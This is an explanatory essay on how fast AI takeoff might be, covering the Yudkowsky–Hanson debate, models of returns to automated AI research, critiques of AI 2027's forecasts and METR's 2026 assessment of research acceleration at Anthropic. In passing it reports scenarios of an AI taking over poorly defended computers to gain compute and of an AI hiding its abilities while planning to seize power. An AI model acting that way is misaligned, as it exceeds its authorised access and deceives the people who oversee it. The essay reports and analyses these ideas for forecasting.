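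In *Disjunctions, Antipredictions, Etc*, a post from December 2008, Yudkowsky wrote that he felt slightly less nervous about a startling conclusion when several arguments supported it and any one of them would be enough. If three independent arguments each have a 50% chance of being sound, the chance that at least one is sound is 87.5%. But his three arguments for speed aren't independent, because each assumes that thinking or computing accounts for most of the time progress takes. If that assumption is wrong, all three may fail.

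### Engineers who think a million times faster

The argument from faster engineers has three premises:

1. Human thinking is one of the main things that set the pace of technological progress.
2. AI will be able to do this thinking enormously faster.
3. The other things progress depends on will not hold it to an ordinary pace.

The first two premises support only the claim that progress will speed up. Yudkowsky was so sure of this claim that he wrote, in posts reprinted in Hanson and Yudkowsky, that he would be "downright indignant" if a superintelligence made slower progress than human engineers. He also needs the third premise to conclude that progress will be fast.

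To support the second premise, Yudkowsky compared neurons, which fire about a hundred times a second, with processors that take two billion steps a second. Processors are twenty million times faster by this measure, but they may need many steps to do what a neuron does in one. He also cited a rule of thumb from neuroscience that whatever the brain does in real time takes fewer than a hundred sequential steps. He suspected that the brain uses so many neurons at once mainly to make up for their slowness, and that a well-designed program on a medium-sized computer cluster could think much faster than a person. He had no such program to test, and he assumed the factor of a million for the sake of the example.

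*Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* quotes a more vivid version from a paper Yudkowsky wrote in 2013. Minds a million times faster than ours would do a year's thinking in 31 seconds. For them, 20.9 hours would be equivalent to the time from the birth of Socrates to the death of the computer scientist Alan Turing. Yudkowsky asks whether such minds would still need a year and a half to produce the next generation of computer hardware. They probably wouldn't, but as the essay notes, inputs other than thinking would then limit how fast they could do it.

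A simple formula shows how much those inputs matter. If a share *f* of the work can't go any faster and the rest goes *s* times faster, then

overall speed-up = 1 / (*f* + (1 − *f*)/*s*)

When *s* is a million, the speed-up is very close to 1/*f* for every share in the table.

| Share of the work that can't go faster | Overall speed-up | Time for ten years of progress |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times | 5 years |
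| 10% | 10 times | 1 year |
| 1% | 100 times | 5 weeks |
| 0.1% | 1,000 times | 4 days |

Ten years of progress in one year would be fast in human terms. If a government took two years to pass a law, twenty years' worth of progress would have happened in the meantime. If the same ten years of progress took five years, the pace would still be unusual, but many people would have time to adjust. Decades of progress could happen in a few weeks only if more than 99% of the work sped up.

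Much of the work wouldn't go faster if the AI thought faster. A medical trial that follows patients for five years takes five years, and a chip factory takes years to build. Even in Yudkowsky's sketch of a fast takeoff, the AI orders custom proteins over the internet and waits 72 hours for laboratories to deliver them. Ten rounds of design and delivery would take a month, however quickly the AI thought.

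However, the share isn't fixed. People run many experiments because they can't easily work out the answer in advance, and a better thinker could run fewer of them or replace some with simulations. Yudkowsky believed that a well-designed mind would need much less data than a human, and that people had made poor use of the data they already had. Better thinking would help most in fields with plenty of data or reliable simulations, and least where somebody has to measure a missing fact, such as how lithium-7 behaves inside a hydrogen bomb.

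Narayanan and Kapoor call such constraints "speed limits". These limits include the slow adjustment of firms and laws, and the need to learn how well a system works by using it in the real world. Self-driving car companies, for example, had to gather experience gradually because mistakes could kill people.

Yudkowsky answers that such limits apply only to an AI whose makers wait for permission. According to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, he seriously claims that AI could end the world before self-driving cars go on general sale, because only the cars need regulators' approval. This is a good reply to the point about institutions, which have little control over what an AI does inside a data centre, but a weaker reply to the points about experiments and chips, which the AI would need even there.

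### Improvements that feed on themselves

Yudkowsky thought the most important reason to expect a fast takeoff was recursion, in which the output of a process improves the process itself. He illustrated the idea with a bond. If it pays $10 a year and the owner spends the interest, the owner has received $300 after thirty years. If the bond cost $100 and the owner buys more bonds at the same 10% rate with each payment, the interest comes to about $1,645. In symbols, the first arrangement gives *y* = *mt*, where *y* is the total return, *t* is time and *m* is a constant. The second gives

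d*y*/d*t* = *my*

so the total grows in proportion to itself. Yudkowsky did not think an equation like this could describe a self-improving AI. He used it to explain why he didn't expect past trends to continue once computers were doing the research.

The argument from recursion runs as follows:

1. An AI that can do AI research can rewrite the methods it thinks with.
2. Each improvement leads to enough further improvement to keep the process going.
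3. Each round takes little time by human standards.
4. The process continues until the AI is far beyond human ability.

To support the second premise, Yudkowsky compared self-improvement with the first controlled nuclear chain reaction, which Enrico Fermi's team produced in Chicago on 2 December 1942. The team had built a pile of uranium and graphite, layer by layer. When a uranium atom splits, it releases neutrons, some of which split other atoms. The average number of further splits that each split causes is called *k*. The reaction dies away if *k* is below 1 and grows if it is above 1.

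Fermi had calculated that *k* would reach 1 between the 56th and 57th layers. With 57 layers in place, the team withdrew the last neutron-absorbing control rod in steps. After each step, the radiation rose and levelled off. In the afternoon Fermi ordered the rod out another twelve inches and said that this time the radiation would keep climbing. At a *k* of 1.0006, the radiation doubled every two minutes. Fermi let the pile run for 28 minutes, so the radiation doubled fourteen times and increased about 16,000-fold. At a *k* of 0.9994, one neutron would have led to a total of about 1,700 before the chain died out.

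A very small change in *k* therefore separates a reaction that stops from one that keeps growing. Yudkowsky expected something similar with AI. He called the analogy inexact, though, because an AI can't keep repeating the same improvement to the same code and has to find new ones.

The comparison supports the second premise better than the third. At a *k* of 1.0006, doubling takes about 1,155 rounds. The pile doubled every two minutes because a round took about a tenth of a second on average. If an AI had the same *k* but each round of self-improvement took a month, doubling would take 96 years. Passing the threshold means growth will continue, but its speed depends on how far *k* is above 1 and how long each round takes.

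Yudkowsky explained earlier examples of recursion as cases where *k* was too low. One was an optimising compiler, a program that makes other programs run faster. Suppose it makes itself 20% faster and uses the time saved to look for further savings. The total gain rises to 24%, then 24.8%, and never exceeds 25%, because each gain is a fifth of the one before.

Another was EURISKO, a program Douglas Lenat wrote in the 1980s. It followed rules of thumb and could revise them, including the rules for making revisions. For example, it began with the rule "investigate extreme cases" and moved on to investigating cases close to the extremes. EURISKO became champion at a war game called Traveller without having played a human before, but its improvements led to too few new ones and its progress stalled. Yudkowsky thought it lacked the kind of insight that lets people skip most of a search. Lenat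 concluded that it didn't know enough, and spent the following decades building a huge store of everyday facts.

### Engelbart and UberTool

Hanson had opened the debate with an imaginary company, UberTool, which asks investors to fund a set of tools that help improve one another. It plans to keep the best versions for itself until its costs are so low that it can enter and dominate most industries. Hanson asked what could persuade an investor that the plan had even a tiny chance of working. Tools often improve one another, he wrote, but such bursts of improvement usually end quickly, and no more than three in human history had greatly changed the growth of the world economy.

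Engelbart, whose team built computer tools partly to help it build better ones, was the closest real example Hanson knew. Yudkowsky gave two reasons why Engelbart's *k* was far below 1.

The tools helped with too little of the work. They made it easier to cut, paste and rearrange text, but the ideas still came from human brains, which the tools didn't change. If Engelbart overestimated the share of a writer's effort spent struggling with the typewriter by a factor of ten, an expected gain of 20% would be only 2%. Hanson asked whether Yudkowsky really believed that modern computers made office workers only 10% more productive. Yudkowsky answered that only gains in making better tools counted, because other gains don't feed back into improving the tools.

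The team also depended on outsiders for nearly all of its progress. If a group produces 1% of the progress it uses, a 50% improvement in its own work speeds up the whole by only 0.5%. Engelbart had to buy chips and electricity, and could not improve how other people made them. Yudkowsky concluded that for a sudden local takeoff to happen, a group has to do as much as possible of the work behind its progress itself.

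This explanation is convincing, but it also gives a reason to doubt the argument from recursion. An AI that writes all its own software is better placed than Engelbart was, but if it depends on people for chips, power and experiments, the work it doesn't do still reduces its gains. The argument from recursion therefore depends on how much of the work AI does, just as the argument from faster engineers does.

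Yudkowsky argued that an AI short of computing power could acquire more. He imagined an AI running on a thousand processors that would need fifty years to carry out its planned changes. It might take over poorly defended computers on the internet or rent more machines. Even if ten thousand times as much computing power made it only ten times as fast, the fifty years would become five, and it would have more hardware for each later improvement. But this scenario depends on the AI starting with little computing power. The leading AI models now run in some of the world's largest data centres, so they have no comparable reserve of computers to take over.

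### Loops that never exploded

Hanson's main objection was that economies are full of factors that speed each other up. Dozens of them usually develop together, he wrote, and the result is nearly always ordinary exponential growth. A model with only two such factors can easily produce an explosion if it leaves out everything that slows them down. In a 2013 post included in his book with Yudkowsky, he added that many dozens of factors had come and gone over the last few million years, while growth had jumped only three times. If "many dozens" means sixty, about one factor in twenty coincided with a jump. He agreed that an AI able to redesign its own mind would be something new, but thought that one more factor was unlikely to cause an explosion by itself.

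Yudkowsky replied that the earlier loops had all relied on the same human brains. Science and writing gave people better ways to use their brains without changing how the brains worked. An AI could change its own equivalent of the brain, so its output would change the system that produced it. He argued that a process like this should either stall quickly or explode. For progress to continue at a pace people could follow, returns would have to diminish at exactly the right rate, which he called an "extremely narrow" keyhole.

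The difference is real, but Hanson pointed out that being able to change a mind doesn't make it easy to find changes that help. He thought minds, like cities, improve as people get thousands of details right. New York's land is worth trillions of dollars because of how the city works, but nobody expects a theory of cities to suddenly make a new city far better than all the others.

Yudkowsky pointed to evolution as evidence that improvements are easy enough to find. Human brains are only about three times as large as one would expect in a primate of our size, yet people can do vastly more than chimpanzees. The later stages of human evolution also didn't take many times longer than the earlier ones. He inferred that evolution, a blind search, had found better brain designs without slowing down, at least up to the human level, so an intelligent search should do better.

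Hanson said he had yet to understand this argument. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who expects a more gradual takeoff, gave a clearer reason for doubt. He argued that evolution didn't select chimpanzees for skill with technology, so there may have been easy gains left to make. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* compares this to a company that forgets to set up a sales department for years, then sees sales jump from almost nothing to millions once it has one. AI companies are always trying to make their systems useful, so they should leave fewer such gains. That weakens the evidence from evolution but doesn't show that returns diminish.

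Christiano also argued that AI will be mediocre at improving itself before it is great at it. He expected people and AI to do the research together, with the AI's share growing, so progress should speed up well before AI can do the research alone. Yudkowsky objected that "before" might mean five days rather than five years. He added that feedback loops don't respond smoothly, since a *k* of 0.999 and a *k* of 1.001 lead to very different results.

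The essay questions both this comparison and the idea that AI will do almost none of the research until it can do all of it. In some laboratories, interns do much of the work but still need a brilliant professor for the hardest problems, so it is possible to be capable of two-thirds of the research without being capable of the rest. Discoveries also remain available, unlike neutrons that escape from the pile, so in a sense any AI that can keep improving itself is past the threshold. In the essay's example, Elon Musk can edit his own brain and takes a year to find a change that raises his IQ by one point. The next change might take longer, because he has already used the easiest one, or less time, because he is now slightly smarter.

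Whether self-improvement speeds up depends on which of these effects is larger. Recursion is a good reason to expect past growth rates to stop holding, but predicting the speed of improvement requires estimates of both effects and of how long each round takes.

### A human pace as a narrow target

Yudkowsky's remaining argument uses what he called an antiprediction, a claim that sounds specific but only denies that the outcome falls in a narrow range. He described a man who put his chance of winning the lottery at fifty-fifty because he would either win or not. Telling him that he won't win rules out only one combination of numbers among millions, though it may sound like a bold prediction. Similarly, saying that real aliens won't look like the humanoid ones often seen on television rules out only a tiny part of the range of possible bodies.

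He applied the same reasoning to the speed of takeoff:

1. An AI's takeoff requires some number of computing steps, one after another.
2. At two billion steps a second, 10<sup>15</sup> steps take about six days and 10<sup>19</sup> take about 160 years.
3. The range between these numbers is narrow, so the true number probably lies outside it.
4. Takeoff therefore lasts less than a week or more than a century.
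5. If one AI would take more than a century, a faster one will overtake it.

Yudkowsky called this "a pretty naive version" of the argument. He offered it as an example of how a forecast based on almost no information can sound startling.

The third step relies on the logarithmic prior, so its result depends on the shortest and longest takeoffs considered possible. If takeoff could last anywhere from a single computing step to the age of the universe, the interval from six days to 160 years gets 15% of the probability. If it could last from an hour to a thousand years, the same interval gets 58% and is no longer a small part of the range.

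The last step also needs more support. A faster AI could overtake a slow one if the slow one were badly designed, but if takeoff is slow because experiments take time, every AI faces the same delay. Without this step, the argument gives no reason to expect a takeoff of less than a week rather than one of more than a century.

There is also reason to expect takeoff to begin at roughly a human pace, because AI research starts out as human research. People choose projects they can finish in weeks or months, and AI takes over the work a piece at a time. When AI first contributes about as much as people do, progress is perhaps twice as fast as before, which is still a human timescale. Takeoff therefore has to pass through a human-paced stage, though that stage may be brief.

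A reader made a similar point in the comments on *Disjunctions, Antipredictions, Etc*. He wrote that progress to the first genius-level AI might happen at a human pace, while Yudkowsky kept arguing that AI must eventually become much faster than that. The antiprediction is a useful warning against assuming that takeoff will last a convenient number of years, but it can't show that takeoff will be quick from the start, since AI could begin at a human pace and still become much faster later.

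### What counts as fast

On 1 December 2008 Yudkowsky said that by "fast" he meant "weeks or hours rather than years or decades". Ten days later, in a list of his positions, he wrote that a takeoff of two years would "still carry the weight of the argument". At two billion steps a second, two years is about 10<sup>17</sup> steps, which is in the middle of the range he had treated as unlikely in his antiprediction.

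Hanson and Yudkowsky also measured the takeoff from different starting points. Hanson understood the claim to be that an AI could go from unimportant to able to take over the world in about a week. He estimated that this would take sixty doublings of its abilities, or one every 2.8 hours. Yudkowsky said this didn't sound right. He expected people to spend some years bringing an AI to a critical point, after which its abilities would grow by a factor of a hundred to a million before it had advanced nanotechnology, and grow further after that. A millionfold increase over two years means a doubling about every five weeks.

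Hanson expected that after the next great transition, the whole economy would double every week to month. Abilities and economic output are different measures, but on these figures the economy Hanson described could grow as fast as the AI Yudkowsky described. In a live debate in 2011, which Hanson and Yudkowsky also reprint, Hanson said, "I agree that growth could happen very quickly." He disagreed with Yudkowsky about whether a single project could account for most of the growth.

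Two years is only a moderate takeoff on Bostrom's scale, where a fast one lasts minutes to days. Christiano instead calls a takeoff slow if world output doubles over some four-year period that ends before the first one-year period in which it doubles. Doubling in four years means growth of about 19% a year, far above anything Moll and Imas expect in advanced economies in the next ten to fifteen years. Most economists could therefore regard a takeoff that Christiano calls slow as explosive growth.

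AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* applied a general version of the test to history, looking for periods when output doubled over some number of years without first having doubled over a period four times as long. This happened between 4000 and 3000 BC, when output doubled in a thousand years, and probably also between 10,000 and 4000 BC. The industrial revolution didn't qualify, because growth had already been speeding up. The test measures how abruptly growth changes rather than how long the change lasts, so it counts the early growth of farming as fast and industry as slow, even though farming took thousands of years to spread.

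The next table applies three definitions to four imaginary takeoffs. It assumes that world output eventually doubles within a single year.

| Takeoff | "Weeks or hours" | Bostrom | Christiano |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three days, with no earlier boom | Yes | Fast | Fast |
| Three days, after output has doubled in four years | Yes | Fast | Slow |
| Two years, with no earlier boom | No | Moderate | Fast |
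| Thirty years, including an early four-year doubling | No | Slow | Slow |

In the second case, Christiano would be right that takeoff was slow and Yudkowsky would be right that it was fast.

Christiano's test can also classify a takeoff as fast even when technical progress is gradual. *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* divides the economy into a part driven by AI and a part driven by everything else. If the AI part starts small and grows very quickly, it may hardly affect total output until just before it transforms the economy.

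A reader replying to the post worked out how quickly this would have to happen. Suppose AI can do everything people do and its output grows at a constant rate. If that output triples every year, total output first doubles within a year when AI goes from matching human output to producing three times as much. Over the previous four years, AI had grown from almost nothing to half of the total, which together with ordinary growth was enough to double output, so the takeoff counts as slow. If AI output grows tenfold each year instead, the first one-year doubling begins when AI produces only an eighth as much as people do. AI has added only about 13% to output by then, so the takeoff counts as fast.

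Yudkowsky rejects world output as a measure of takeoff because it could look normal almost to the end. Regulation could keep useful AI out of the economy for years, and an AI planning to seize power might hide its abilities until it was ready. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* gives the example of an AI whose IQ triples every year. The rise from 5 to 15 leads to a paper in a minor journal, while the rise from 66 to 200 transforms society. Researchers looking back might see a steady trend, while everyone else remembers a sudden change.

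The evidence needed to show that takeoff will be "fast in human terms" therefore depends on how long a person thinks it will take. Suppose takeoff involves as much progress as people would make in thirty years. To finish it in two years, AI has to make the whole process fifteen times faster, which is impossible if more than about 7% of the work can't go faster. To finish it in two weeks, AI has to make the process nearly 800 times faster, and the limit falls to about 0.1%.

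## Models that put numbers on takeoff speed

Yudkowsky and Hanson argued in words about whether better AI would speed up research more than the growing difficulty of finding improvements would slow it down. In the 2020s, several researchers expressed these two effects as equations and tried to measure them.

### The simplest model

Let *S* be the quality of AI software, meaning how much an AI can do with a fixed amount of computing power. Let *E* be all the research effort that has gone into the software so far. Suppose the two are related by

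*S* = *E*<sup>*r*</sup>

The exponent *r*, the returns to research, is the number of times software quality doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Doubling that effort makes the software four times as good if *r* is 2, but only 41% better if *r* is 0.5.

Now suppose AI takes over all the research and the stock of computers stays the same. Software that is twice as good does twice as much research in a day, so effort builds up at a rate proportional to quality:

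d*E*/d*t* = *cS*

where *c* is a constant. To double *S*, the AI has to multiply *E* by 2<sup>1/*r*</sup>, so each doubling takes 2<sup>1/*r*</sup> times as much research as the one before. But the AI is also working twice as fast as it was one doubling earlier. Dividing the extra work by the extra speed gives the time for each doubling relative to the last:

2<sup>1/*r*</sup> / 2 = 2<sup>1/*r* − 1</sup>

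With an *r* of 2, each doubling of software quality takes 1.41 times as much research as the one before. The research goes twice as fast, so the doubling takes 0.71 times as long. If the first doubling takes a year, the second takes eight and a half months and the third takes six. Infinitely many doublings would fit into about 3.4 years. The table instead assumes that the first doubling takes six months. Ten doublings make software about a thousand times as good.

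| *r* | Time for each doubling, relative to the last | All doublings together, relative to the first | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.6 | 0.61 | 2.5 times | 15 months |
| 2 | 0.71 | 3.4 times | 20 months |
| 1.2 | 0.89 | 9.2 times | 3 years |
| 1 | 1 | No limit | 5 years |
| 0.8 | 1.19 | No limit | 12 years |
| 0.4 | 2.83 | No limit | 9,000 years |

Software can't become infinitely good, so the formula must stop working at some point, like Roodman's curve for the world economy. Until then, progress speeds up if *r* is above 1 and slows down if it is below 1. Predicting that progress will speed up therefore means predicting that *r* is above 1, at least once AI is doing all the research. *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?*, from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, likewise treats AI improving AI as one positive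 feedback loop among many and examines when such loops lead to accelerating growth.

Yudkowsky had argued that people could keep up with AI's improvement only if returns diminished at exactly the right rate, which he thought unlikely. In the model, perfectly steady growth does require an *r* of exactly 1, but growth looks steady for a long time if *r* is close to 1. The doubling time halves after *r*/(*r* − 1) doublings. That takes six doublings if *r* is 1.2, by which time software is 64 times as good, and 21 doublings if *r* is 1.05, by which time it is about two million times as good. People could therefore keep up for a while over a wider range of *r* values than he suggested.

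The model leaves out experiments, which need computing power as well as ideas. Suppose that doubling the speed of the AI's thinking makes research only 41% faster, because the computers available for experiments stay the same. Each doubling then takes 2<sup>1/*r* − 1/2</sup> times as long as the last, and progress accelerates only if *r* is above 2. The need for computing power also makes *r* harder to estimate from history, because the number of researchers and their computing power grew together.

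### Estimates before AI did much of the research

Tom Davidson's 2023 report for Open Philanthropy measures takeoff as the time from 20% to full automation of cognitive tasks. His model tracks effective compute, which combines computing power with improvements in methods. *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) defines the increase in effective compute between two AI models as the factor by which computing power would have had to grow for the older methods to match the newer model. If a developer uses twice as much computing power, and better methods halve the amount needed for a given result, effective compute grows fourfold.

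In Davidson's central case, automating every task takes about 10,000 times as much effective compute as automating a fifth of them. The length of takeoff is the time needed to cross that gap. If effective compute grew tenfold a year, this would take four years. But in the model, partly automated research speeds up the improvement of chips and software, and the prospect of profit attracts more investment, so Davidson's central estimate was about three years. That estimate depended heavily on the size of the gap, for which he had only indirect evidence, such as how much animals' abilities differ with brain size.

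Davidson's later work looked at software alone. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* points out that AI could find software improvements that run on existing chips, which matters because sceptics often doubt that AI could build better chips quickly enough for an explosion in its abilities. In the full paper, Eth and Davidson (2025) concluded from past data that feedback could overcome diminishing returns once AI automates AI research.

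Estimating *r* from past data is simple in principle. If software quality doubled six times while total research effort doubled five times, *r* is 6/5, or 1.2. But nobody recorded total effort, so researchers have to choose a stand-in, such as the number of people publishing in a field. They also have to assume that future discoveries will get harder at about the same rate as past ones did.

Davidson and Houlden, in *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?* (2025), combined an estimate of *r* with three other quantities: how much faster software progress becomes when AI first automates the research, how far software can improve before it reaches its limits, and how much is lost when many AIs work in parallel, since a hundred researchers don't make discoveries a hundred times as fast as one. Their central estimate of *r* was 1.2, in a range from 0.4 to 3.6.

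Forethought's summary of the results gives about a 60% chance that the explosion would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one calendar year, and about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten. A year of progress here means progress at recent rates from both software and computing power. That leaves about a 40% chance of three to ten years' progress, and about a 40% chance of less than three years' progress or none.

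Davidson and Houlden put little faith in the exact figures, which is sensible given the table above. Across their range for *r*, the simplest model's time for ten doublings goes from 15 months to 9,000 years. If every doubling of *r* within that range is equally likely, the chance that *r* is above 1 is 58%, so their data barely favoured acceleration over slowing down. The full model is still useful because it gives a probability for each size of explosion and shows which measurements would change those probabilities. *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?* also notes that it leaves out chip research, growing investment and partial automation, all of which Davidson's 2023 model covered. Of these, partial automation matters most for testing, since it comes first and people can observe it.

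### AI 2027 and titotal's critique

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project published AI 2027, a month-by-month scenario in which AI takes over AI research during 2027. One of the two forecasting models that supported its dates extended a trend in METR's measurements of time horizons. An AI's time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do the tasks that the AI can complete with a given reliability, such as 80%.

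*A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (2025), by a physicist who writes under the name titotal, examines the code behind the AI 2027 forecast. One version of the time-horizon model assumed that each doubling would take 10% less time than the one before. Infinitely many doublings would then take only ten times as long as the first, by the same arithmetic as in the model of *r*. If the first doubling takes four and a half months, AI reaches an infinite time horizon in under four years, whatever its time horizon at the start.

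This worried titotal because the date came mostly from the assumed shape of the curve. The curve reaches tasks that take a working month in about 28 months if it starts from 15-minute tasks, and in about 39 months if it starts from one-second tasks. Making the AI 900 times less capable at the start therefore delays the result by less than a year. titotal argued that the few data points available fitted many other shapes about as well. titotal didn't object to people playing with simple models, but thought these were far too weak to base major decisions on.

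Eli Lifland, who had led the work on the models, accepted some of the criticisms and corrected several errors, but defended the accelerating curve. People can keep working on a project of almost any length, so an AI that fully matched them would have no upper limit on its time horizon. A plain exponential never reaches infinity. This is a fair reason to expect the curve to bend upwards eventually, but it doesn't establish when or by how much. If each doubling took 5% less time than the one before, instead of 10% less, the time horizon would become infinite in seven and a half years instead of under four.

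The authors later moved closer to titotal's view on this point. In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that using time horizons had "huge weaknesses". They said that nobody knew which time horizon, if any, corresponded to automating all coding, and that people disagreed strongly about how sharply the trend should bend, which could lead to very different dates.

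### The AI Futures Model

In December 2025, the AI Futures Project replaced the old models with a single one, the AI Futures Model. In its three stages, AI first automates coding, then automates the choice of which experiments to run ("research taste"), and then improves itself far beyond human ability. Progress in each stage raises effective compute, which speeds up further progress by making AI better at coding and choosing experiments.

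In the model, an Automated Coder is an AI so good at coding that the leading company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for it. A Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) is an AI so good at research that a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI.

The new model gave later dates than AI 2027 had, largely because it projected that AI would speed up research less before coding was fully automated. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead then moved their forecasts earlier. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), published in April, reported that coding agents had improved faster than they expected. They cut their estimates of the doubling time of METR's time horizon from five and a half months to four or four and a half. Kokotajlo also cut his estimate of the time horizon needed for an Automated Coder from three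 years to one, because a new AI model had impressed him.

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median for an Automated Coder | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

The medians make the forecasts look more precise than they are. In August, Lifland's 80% range ran from June 2027 to October 2070, and Brendan Halstead's from January 2027 to January 2050. Kokotajlo's was much narrower, ending in April 2030. All three used the same model and much the same evidence, so the differences came largely from judgement. They were also forecasting what would happen if companies went as fast as they technically could.

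By then Lifland and colleagues preferred to extrapolate how much AI speeds up coding. For their simplest version, Kokotajlo estimated that AI was making programmers twice as fast, that the speed multiplier minus 1 was doubling every five months, and that an Automated Coder would make them 20 times as fast. The multiplier minus 1 therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. This puts the arrival of the Automated Coder in May 2028.

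The inputs are less certain than the arithmetic. A METR study of programmers found a speed-up of only 1.04 to 1.2 times, though METR thought people who expected AI to help were less likely to have taken part. An internal survey at Anthropic in April gave an average of about four times. Kokotajlo's estimate of two times was a judgement about how much to trust each result.

Kokotajlo got similar dates from three methods, based on time horizons, the speed-up in coding and revenue, and the authors found this somewhat reassuring. But the methods differed only in how they estimated the effective compute an Automated Coder would need. The rest of the model was the same, so their agreement couldn't reveal a mistake in it.

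### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The best test of these takeoff models so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November 2026. METR used what it had learned inside the company to assess whether Anthropic was improving its AI models faster than before and how much of any acceleration came from AI.

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes the method. Between 12 August and 29 October, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff studied internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use, and held about fifteen interviews. METR took no payment. It disclosed that one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without this conflict had reviewed that person's work.

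METR relied on records and conversations. Brinsa (2026) explains in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that METR neither asked for nor received access to try unreleased models itself. But the records included those models' scores and the dates when most employees could start using them. This information matters because a company can use a model in its own research long before the public sees it, or without ever releasing it.

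Most of the team judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised by 1.3 times or 3 times. Well-specified tasks have clear goals and results that a person or another AI can grade. How far this estimate applies to open-ended work is uncertain.

The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many benchmarks into one figure. According to Brinsa, this index rose about 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The interval covers uncertainty about each model's score but not about how to do the analysis, and those choices mattered more:

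| Analysis | Rate of progress compared with the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Main analysis | 1.9 times |
| Other assumptions, mainly about how hard the benchmark tasks are | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Including models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, with 1.3 or 3 unsurprising |

Most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well. A figure of 1.1 times would leave hardly any acceleration to explain. METR gave two possible reasons why the figure was lower with all developers included. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models' abilities, which would exaggerate the later rise, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

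A combined trend can also mislead about what any single company is doing. The writer Benjamin Todd showed this with revenue earlier in 2026, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold. Their combined revenue grew faster each year as Anthropic's share rose, which didn't require either company's growth to speed up.

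### How much of the acceleration came from AI

A faster pace supports the models of takeoff only if AI is causing it. METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute, the computing power used to create models, as the cause. It thought other factors had played a large part in late 2025, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026. Brinsa reports that Anthropic's staff disagreed about AI's share. One researcher said AI had made it practical to try many ideas that would once have taken a day or two each to program, while another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

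In an April analysis, Epoch AI attributed the acceleration in three public measures to reasoning models. That is a reason for caution here, because a new kind of model can speed up progress for a while even if AI didn't do the research behind it.

Readers can't check METR's answer because Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information. METR says it could share its main conclusions freely, but that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers go faster. This included estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. Anthropic's Sam McCandlish, in a post Brinsa quotes, agreed with many of the conclusions and admitted that the redactions made them harder to check. Outsiders therefore have to treat the 80% largely as expert testimony. METR had seen far more than any other outside group, but it described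 the figure as a guess.

METR also said that AI could not yet make major contributions to the most important parts of training without people, though Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life". Chan and Huamani (2026) reported in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR found no bottleneck, such as a shortage of computing power or data, holding progress back. In *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, Lorica (2026) considered the central finding significant despite the caveats.

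The exact figure mattered because Anthropic's safety policy attaches consequences to progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, provided that AI is a plausible cause. In August, Anthropic said in its public risk report that AI was speeding up research "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR calculated from the private version that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the company's July models posed little risk of catastrophe, but said they might already have crossed an early warning threshold. The uncertainty in any of these estimates is much larger than the difference between 1.97 and 2, so the measurement could not establish whether Anthropic had reached the twofold threshold.

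### How the forecasts changed

On 10 November, five days after METR's assessment, the AI Futures Project revised its forecasts. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that AI had sped up progress to 1.7 times the rate it would otherwise have had. The index was rising 1.9 times as fast as before, and adding 80% of the extra 0.9 to the original rate of 1 gives roughly the same figure.

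Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo, whose distribution had the fastest progress, had put the chance of a speed-up of at least 1.7 times by November 2026 at under 4%. He had also put the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher before 2029 at 50%. Now all the authors expected one in 2027, if nobody deliberately slowed development. They gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. Of the many influences they cited, METR's assessment was the largest.

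They reached the new dates in several ways. The table gives the arrival of a Superhuman AI Researcher under each.

| Method | Date |
|---|---|
| AI Futures Model, keeping only simulated histories with a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 (median) |
| Extending recent progress in research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extending the speed-up in software research per point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
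| Extending Anthropic's figures for the share of research tasks AI does | Late 2027 |
| Extending staff's own reports of how much AI speeds them up | Mid-2028 |

For the first row, the authors ran the model many times with different inputs, threw out the runs that disagreed with the new November figure, and looked at what the remaining runs predicted. When they also required the runs to match a speed-up of 1.2 times in May, the predicted date moved later, because growth from 1.2 to 1.7 over six months was slower than in most of the runs that had matched the November figure alone. Estimating how quickly the speed of research is changing takes at least two measurements, since one gives only the speed at a single time.

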